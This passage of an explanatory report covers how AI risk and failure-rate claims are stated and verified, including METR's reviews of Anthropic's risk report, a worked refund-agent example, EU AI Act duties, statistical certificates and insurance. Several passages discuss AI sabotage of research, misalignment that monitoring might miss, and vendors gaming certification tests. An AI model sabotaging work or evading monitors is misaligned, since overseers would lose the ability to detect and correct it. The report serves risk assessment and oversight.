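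According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Anthropic argued that its individual claims supported a rating of "very low" but raised the rating to "low" because its uncertainty had increased. The change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic found more danger. Raising the rating for extra doubt is sensible, and the doubt-adjusted bound does the same with numbers. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the risk or the doubt has grown. The argument for the rating also uses phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which will mean different things to different readers unless numbers accompany them.

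METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave separate judgements of the risk and the evidence:

- **Level of risk:** their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call it low, mainly because its language models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, which aims to make language models behave as intended.
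- **Strength of evidence:** they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The second judgement limits how much anyone can learn from the first. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's methods would rate 90% of safe language models "low", but also 60% of dangerous ones. Someone who was 95% sure that a model was safe before seeing a "low" rating would be about 97% sure afterwards, so the rating could easily be correct and still add little.

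The reason for the low rating also affects how long it will last. If the risk is low because a language model can't yet carry out a complicated sabotage plan, the rating may not hold for a more capable successor. A rating based on strong safeguards would be easier to carry over, provided they worked as well on the new model. Readers can't tell from the word "low" alone which kind of argument the rating depends on.

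The October review was short and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it removed nothing. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider using the public version would therefore probably have underestimated the model doubt.

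METR (2026) had separated the two judgements before, in its May review of Anthropic's earlier claim of a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable language model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests. As with the collider arguments, the conclusion was probably true although the argument for it was flawed.

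Readers can't easily check a judgement based on secret evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July language models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. For the related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR described the kinds of evidence that were missing and warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

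Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since the details could help competitors or attackers, but a deployer that can't see the evidence has to allow for more doubt.

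System cards, the documents that companies publish with new language models, sometimes describe the evidence well without giving a probability. METR's (2026) summary in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the evidence for its assessment: 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests that METR ran. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had been able to edit the text. For the earlier Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The description makes clear that this judgement goes beyond the test results, but readers can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%.

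A record of past errors is more useful for estimating model doubt, and Williams and colleagues provide one for their forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. Their median error was a factor of 1.5, but their forecast for browser-tool misuse was off by a factor of 20. They also reported that their method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A deployer could use this record to judge the next forecast, though the median error gives little indication of how often very large errors will occur.

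### Two versions of the vendor's claim

The bare claim is: "The agent violates policy in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks."

A full statement, with invented details, might look like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent pays a refund outside the written policy. Refunds that the payment check blocks don't count. |
| Unit | One customer-service task, from the first message until the case closes |
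| Version | Release 4.2, with the tools and instructions in use on 1 November |
| Operating conditions | The deployer's usual requests, of which 5% to 15% are disputes, with no organised attacks |
| Data | 30,000 different tasks, chosen at random from the past six months and run once each in a copy of the customer database. An AI judge checked every task, people reviewed the ones it flagged, and they found no violations. |
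| Interval | 0 to 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, or at most 20 violations a month |
| Main untested assumptions | The judge misses no violations. The agent behaves no better in tests than in real use. Future requests will resemble past ones. |
| Model doubt | 5%, estimated by the deployer's reviewers |
| Fallback bound | 1 in 100, because the payment system stops after 2,000 refunds a month |
| Doubt-adjusted bound | About 6 in 10,000, or 119 violations a month |
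| Grounds for withdrawing the claim | The language model, tools or instructions change; accountants find 30 or more forbidden refunds in a month; or the judge misses more than a tenth of planted violations. |

The limit of 30 refunds allows for chance variation. An agent that fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 tasks has about a 2% chance of reaching that limit in any given month, so the deployer would wrongly withdraw the claim about once every four years. The accountants have to check the payments themselves instead of relying on the AI judge.

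The interval allows only for luck in a sound test, so the model doubt has its own row. The same 30,000 clean tasks support several claims, depending on how much confidence the vendor wants:

| Confidence | Upper bound | Violations a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 43,000 | 5 |
| 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 in 6,500 | 31 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 4,300 | 46 |

If the test was sound, the rate is therefore very unlikely to be much worse than claimed, so nearly all the danger comes from the chance that the test was unsound. The table also shows why a bound means little without its confidence level, since a vendor could use the same test to advertise "fewer than 1 in 43,000".

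Barrett and colleagues describe the same choice in safety cases, where a developer can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. They compare confidence in a claim to trust in a weather forecast, which depends on how often the forecaster's earlier predictions came true. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), Bradley, Helgeson and Hill suggest reporting several ranges at different levels of confidence and using the more cautious ones when more is at stake. A deployer could therefore use the 95% row for everyday refunds and the 99.9% row for large payments, but it would still have to add the model doubt to either.

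### One adjusted number or separate parts

The main advantage of a single adjusted number is that readers don't have to do the calculation. Few people who saw "1 in 10,000" and "5% doubt" would work out that they should allow for 119 violations a month, 100 of them due to the doubt. Even readers who knew the formula couldn't work this out without the fallback bound.

But the single number is a poor guide to what the deployer should do next. The two agents from the start of this section both have a figure of about 119. One has already been tested thoroughly, so more testing would hardly change its figure. For the other, a good independent check could remove most of the doubt and bring the figure close to 20. The two agents also need different plans, because only the second could produce 2,000 violations in a month.

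Expert readers can use these distinctions. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser divided confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could shift the estimate. In their experiment, each of these affected national security professionals' views of a decision differently. A deployer's risk managers should therefore get the full statement, including the adjusted bound so that they don't each have to calculate it.

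A table with eleven rows is too much detail for most customers or journalists. A vendor could tell them, "We expect at most 20 wrongly paid refunds a month. There is about a 1 in 20 chance that our testing was flawed, and if it was, there could be up to 2,000." This wording uses numbers and ranges, which in the experiments did little harm to trust, and avoids terms such as "model doubt" and "low confidence". For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence visually where possible. The vendor could draw 100 squares, with 95 labelled "20 or fewer" and 5 labelled "up to 2,000".

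The two-part sentence still has a disadvantage for the vendor. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely but are perceived to be less certain* (2019), Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues found that people consider wide ranges less certain than narrow ones, even though a wide range is more likely to contain the right answer. A vendor that admits to a possible 2,000 violations may therefore seem less competent than one that mentions only the 20.

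People will often repeat only one figure from whatever the vendor publishes. If they repeat 1 in 10,000, they leave out more than four-fifths of the violations the deployer should allow for. The doubt-adjusted bound of 6 in 10,000 is the safer headline figure, with the separate parts available to anyone who wants to know how it was calculated.

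## How regulators and deployers can act on a claimed probability

A deployer that allows for 119 violations a month still has to decide whether 119 is too many. A regulator could decide this by setting a maximum failure rate, but as of late 2026 the main AI laws let companies set their own.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. *Article 9* requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It chooses the thresholds itself, but must do so before testing. *Article 15* similarly requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions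 for use.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An agent that pays shop refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

Technical standards will give providers more detail but probably won't set a numerical limit on risk. The draft standard on risk management requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) from the German standards institute, DIN. The same page gives 11 November as the date the German public enquiry on the draft closed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets AI standards skip the final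 vote after a successful enquiry and defers comments to the next version. Anyone who asked for a numerical limit may therefore wait a long time for one. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first finished standard, which the EU recognised in October, covers quality management.

Outsiders will seldom check the limits that providers choose. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including recruitment and education, providers assess their own systems without a third party (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). The July amendments strengthened outside checks for AI in regulated products but did not change self-assessment for these uses.

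The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI, including large language models. Under the version published in 2025, companies should define their own criteria for accepting severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers another part of the code, which says companies must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk, and give those people adequate resources.

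The United States had no binding federal AI law in early 2026 (Levy and Perl, *Bounding the Black Box*, 2026), but some states had passed their own. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, required "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by AI. Neither law, as enacted, set a maximum failure rate.

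### A certificate in two stages

Levy and Perl want public authorities to set the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, over which it must hold. They compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die in accidents. A statistical test would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was no higher than δ.

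Their test, RoMA, is designed for neural networks that sort inputs into categories and give each category a confidence score. It works like this:

1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian.
2. Make many randomly altered copies, none altered by more than ε.
3. Record the highest score the network gives to any wrong category for each copy.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If not, rescale them and check again.
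5. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong category would score high enough to count as a failure.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

The bell curve lets the test estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear among the copies. Suppose the wrong scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and a score above 0.50 is a failure. The bell curve gives a failure rate of about 1 in 11,000, even if none of a few hundred copies failed. But if extreme scores are more common than the curve implies, the estimate can be far too low. A t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation gives a rate of about 1 in 425. A normality test on a few hundred copies can easily miss the difference, because the two distributions look much alike near the middle.

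Language models often fail the normality check. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the models' scores often didn't follow a bell curve even after rescaling, so RoMA couldn't provide a valid certificate. Its estimates were still close to the exact answers. It estimated that 94.44% of altered inputs were handled correctly when the exact figure was 94.61%, and 93.94% when it was 93.84%. But the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is 17 times the 0.01% failure rate that the refund agent's vendor claims.

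Levy and Perl suggest that testers whose scores do not follow the curve look for a similar range of variations where they do, such as replacing words with synonyms, and state clearly what the certificate leaves out. This weakens the first stage, in which the authority is supposed to choose the range according to how people will use the system, because the new range may leave out variations that occur in real use, such as customers' typing errors.

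The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks, because RoMA measures only random variation. This is a large omission for an agent that pays out money. RoMA is also hard to apply to an agent that takes 50 steps to handle a refund, because such an agent doesn't produce a single score for "wrong answer".

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and a limit of 1 failure in a billion per hour, but they don't report a measured failure rate. The margin of error in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for averages. To get the margin down to 1 in a billion with 99% confidence, a tester would need

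n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

images. The result would be a failure rate per image, which the tester would still have to convert into a rate per hour. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative and could keep safe systems from passing.

Counting failures is simpler and suits agents better. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes how the inspection company TÜV Austria audits AI. The developer defines where the system will be used, how to draw random samples from that use, and the minimum performance it must achieve. Testers then count correct results. Suppose the system must be more than 90% accurate. A system with exactly 90% accuracy would get at least 94 of 100 cases right about 12% of the time, so a score of 94 isn't enough to pass. The same system would get at least 188 of 200 right only 3% of the time, so that score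 is enough. The same reasoning gives the zero-failure bound, which applies to much rarer failures.

### Arguments over fixed limits

A public limit makes the choice of acceptable risk visible, so the people affected can dispute it. It also lets people compare vendors, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test. Small deployers would benefit most, since few of them can run 30,000 test tasks.

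Vendors could game this test, though, by submitting several versions of an agent. If a vendor submitted ten versions, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, there would be a 40% chance that at least one completed 30,000 tasks without a failure. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that such repeated testing raises the risk of a false conclusion. To keep the chance that any of the ten passes at 5%, a regulator would have to record every attempt and require about 53,000 tasks without a failure from each version.

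A certificate can also make a failure probability look more precise than the evidence supports. Someone who sees only "pass" won't know that the doubt-adjusted bound may be six times the certified rate, as it is for the refund agent.

The hardest problem is defining the domain. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in the format of harmful requests made language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A written definition is unlikely to anticipate every such change. TÜV Austria's definitions are also written in ordinary language, which people will read differently, so Schweighofer and colleagues rely on what an "average informed user" would understand.

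The overall failure probability also depends on the mix of cases within the domain. Levy and Perl would divide the total limit into a budget for each condition, weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose disputes make up 10% of refund tasks and the agent violates policy in 1 of 2,000 disputes. Disputes then use up half of a total limit of 1 in 10,000, so the agent can violate policy in at most 1 of 18,000 routine tasks. If disputes rise to 20% of tasks, they use up the whole limit.

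A fixed limit therefore makes sense for a narrow, countable event, such as a payment outside a written policy, in a business whose requests are fairly stable. It is much less suitable for general-purpose agents, because their failures range from a clumsy email to a deleted database.

### Other ways to regulate

A regulator can set the lowest failure probability it will accept in any claim, as British nuclear regulators do for software. If that limit were 1 in 1,000 for an LLM agent, the refund deployer would have to plan for 200 violations a month, whatever the vendor's tests showed. This protects against overconfident claims, but it gives vendors little reason to reduce failure rates below the limit.

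The deployer could make up the difference with a second safeguard. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. A payment check that misses 1% of forbidden refunds would reduce 200 a month to 2. But if it misses 10% of the forbidden refunds this agent tends to make, 20 would get through. The regulator should therefore ask for the check's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes.

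It can also license the agent in stages:

| Stage | Tasks | What the agent may do | What a clean record supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | Propose refunds for staff to approve | At most 1 violation in 1,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | Pay up to $100, with staff checking every payment | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 a month | Pay up to $100, with regular audits | Depends on continued monitoring |

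If the regulator allows no violations in stage 2, it will reject about a quarter of agents whose true violation rate is a tenth of the limit. It could instead extend the stage to 47,400 tasks after a single violation. That would cut these wrongful rejections to about 7%, but raise the chance of passing an agent exactly at the limit from 5% to about 8%.

Such trials could take place in the regulatory sandboxes that every EU member state must have by August 2027. In a sandbox, companies can test AI for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The plan could specify the size of each stage and the number of violations that would end it.

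Finally, a regulator can make permission depend on what happens in use. Jacobs and colleagues consider monitoring in operation essential because an AI system's performance can deteriorate after approval. The amended Act requires the European Commission to publish a template for monitoring plans by September 2027. The Act also directs many companies that build high-risk systems on their own general-purpose AI to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

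Incident reports alone don't give a failure rate. Twelve incidents would mean a rate of 1 in 200,000 if the agent had done 2.4 million tasks, but 1 in 2,000 if it had done 24,000. American regulators have this problem with robotaxis, whose operators must report crashes but not miles. Agent vendors and deployers should have to report the number of tasks along with the incidents.

### The deployer's decision

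Suppose the refund agent would save the deployer $50,000 a month compared with human staff, after paying the vendor and allowing for the staff's own mistakes. Each forbidden refund costs $200 on average, including the time spent dealing with it. At the claimed limit of 20 a month, these refunds would cost $4,000. At the doubt-adjusted figure of 119, they would cost $23,800.

The agent stops being worthwhile at 50,000 / 200 = 250 violations a month, or 1 in 800 tasks. Both figures are well below that, so the deployer can go ahead without settling which is right. With costlier violations, the answer may change:

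| Average cost of a violation | Break-even number a month | Net result with 20 violations | Net result with 119 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 250 | $46,000 gain | $26,200 gain |
| $1,000 | 50 | $30,000 gain | $69,000 loss |
| $5,000 | 10 | $50,000 loss | $545,000 loss |

The two figures lead to opposite decisions when a violation costs between about $420 and $2,500. In that range the deployer should look for better evidence before going ahead.

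At $200 per violation, the decision depends on how much the deployer doubts the vendor's claim. With a fallback bound of 1 in 100, about 12% doubt raises the expected number of violations to 250 a month. A deployer that can't say whether its doubt is nearer 5% or 20% should have someone independent check the vendor's test. Learning that the agent's true rate is 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would lower the expected cost by only $2,000 a month.

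An average also doesn't show the worst case. If the claim is wrong and the agent fails in 1 of 100 tasks, the deployer would lose $400,000 in a month. The deployer can limit that loss by starting with a pilot of 20,000 tasks, which takes about three days. If the payment system stops after 200 refunds, forbidden refunds can't cost more than about $40,000 during the pilot. The agent should have no permission to make large payments or delete records, because a three-day pilot provides almost no evidence about very rare disasters.

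### Failures in the first 20,000 tasks

An agent at the claimed limit would average two violations in the pilot, so three or four could easily be bad luck. The chance of five or more is 5.3%. The chance of six or more is only 1.7%, so six violations should count against the claim.

| True failure rate | Average violations in 20,000 tasks | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1.7% |
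| 2 in 10,000 | 4 | 21% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 10 | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% |

The pilot would almost certainly detect a violation rate ten times higher than claimed, but it would usually miss one that is twice the claimed rate. Even if the agent completed all 20,000 tasks without a violation, the pilot would show only that the rate is below 1 in 6,700, at 95% confidence.

Six violations are evidence against the vendor's claim, but not necessarily a reason to give up the agent. With six, the 95% upper bound is 118 violations a month, less than half the break-even number of 250. The bound stays below 250 with up to 16 violations in the pilot. At $200 per violation, the deployer could reasonably pause at the sixth to find out why the vendor's test was wrong, and end the pilot at the seventeenth. If each violation cost $1,000, the deployer could accept no more than one in the pilot,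 because two would put the upper bound above the break-even number of 50 a month.

The deployer can pause as soon as the sixth violation appears without increasing the 1.7% chance of a false alarm. But if it started a new count every 20,000 tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 15% a month. The limit of 30 violations a month in the full written statement is more suitable for normal operation.

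These limits assume that someone finds every violation quickly. If reviewers catch only half, finding four violations is as surprising as finding six would be if they caught them all. Delay also increases losses. An agent that fails in 1 of 100 tasks would reach its sixth violation in about two hours, at a cost of $1,200. If accountants took another day to notice, it would commit about 67 more violations and lose another $13,400, unless the limit on total refunds stopped it first.

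### What insurers do

Insurance may not protect a deployer if the claimed probability is wrong. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes one that removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as those involving advertising. By July insurers were increasingly applying to state regulators to use the wording. The definition of generative AI quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* applies to any trained system that can create "content or responses", which would include an LLM agent.

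Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the head of the insurance broker Marsh objects to broad AI exclusions and wants a more nuanced approach. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects legal fights over what the exclusions cover.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their existing policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But those policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in. An agent that pays a forbidden refund may be using access the deployer gave it, with no attacker involved. Some insurers may decide that their cyber policies don't cover a costly decision by an agent working as designed. A few companies, including Armilla AI and Munich Re, sell separate policies for AI that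 performs worse than expected.

Insurers have few past losses to base prices on. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. Deployers may have had few losses, or they may not have reported them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to help the United States develop a robust market for AI insurance.

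Until insurers have more data on losses, they could ask deployers about their safeguards, as cyber insurers do. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, recommends this because lower premiums would reward good practice. However, insurers would have to ask new questions. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) gives a figure of 92% for the share of AI incidents in which standard cyber controls didn't help. That article is about Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters.

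A vendor's claimed failure rate is a poor substitute for loss data, partly because one wrong claim can affect many customers. Suppose an insurer covers fifty deployers like this one that all use the same agent. If the claim is right, their losses will total about $200,000 a month. If it is wrong, all fifty could have 2,000 violations at once, for a total of $20 million. If the fifty used unrelated agents, each with the same 5% chance that its claim is wrong, the insurer would expect two or three wrong claims. This shared risk helps explain why some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI system causes losses at many companies.

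The deployer could instead ask the vendor to pay for every forbidden refund above 30 a month. This promise would cost the vendor less than $10 a month on average if the agent meets its claim, but $394,000 a month if the agent fails in 1 of 100 tasks. A vendor might refuse because it can't afford the risk or can't control how the deployer uses the agent, but its answer would still help the deployer judge how much the vendor trusts its own number.
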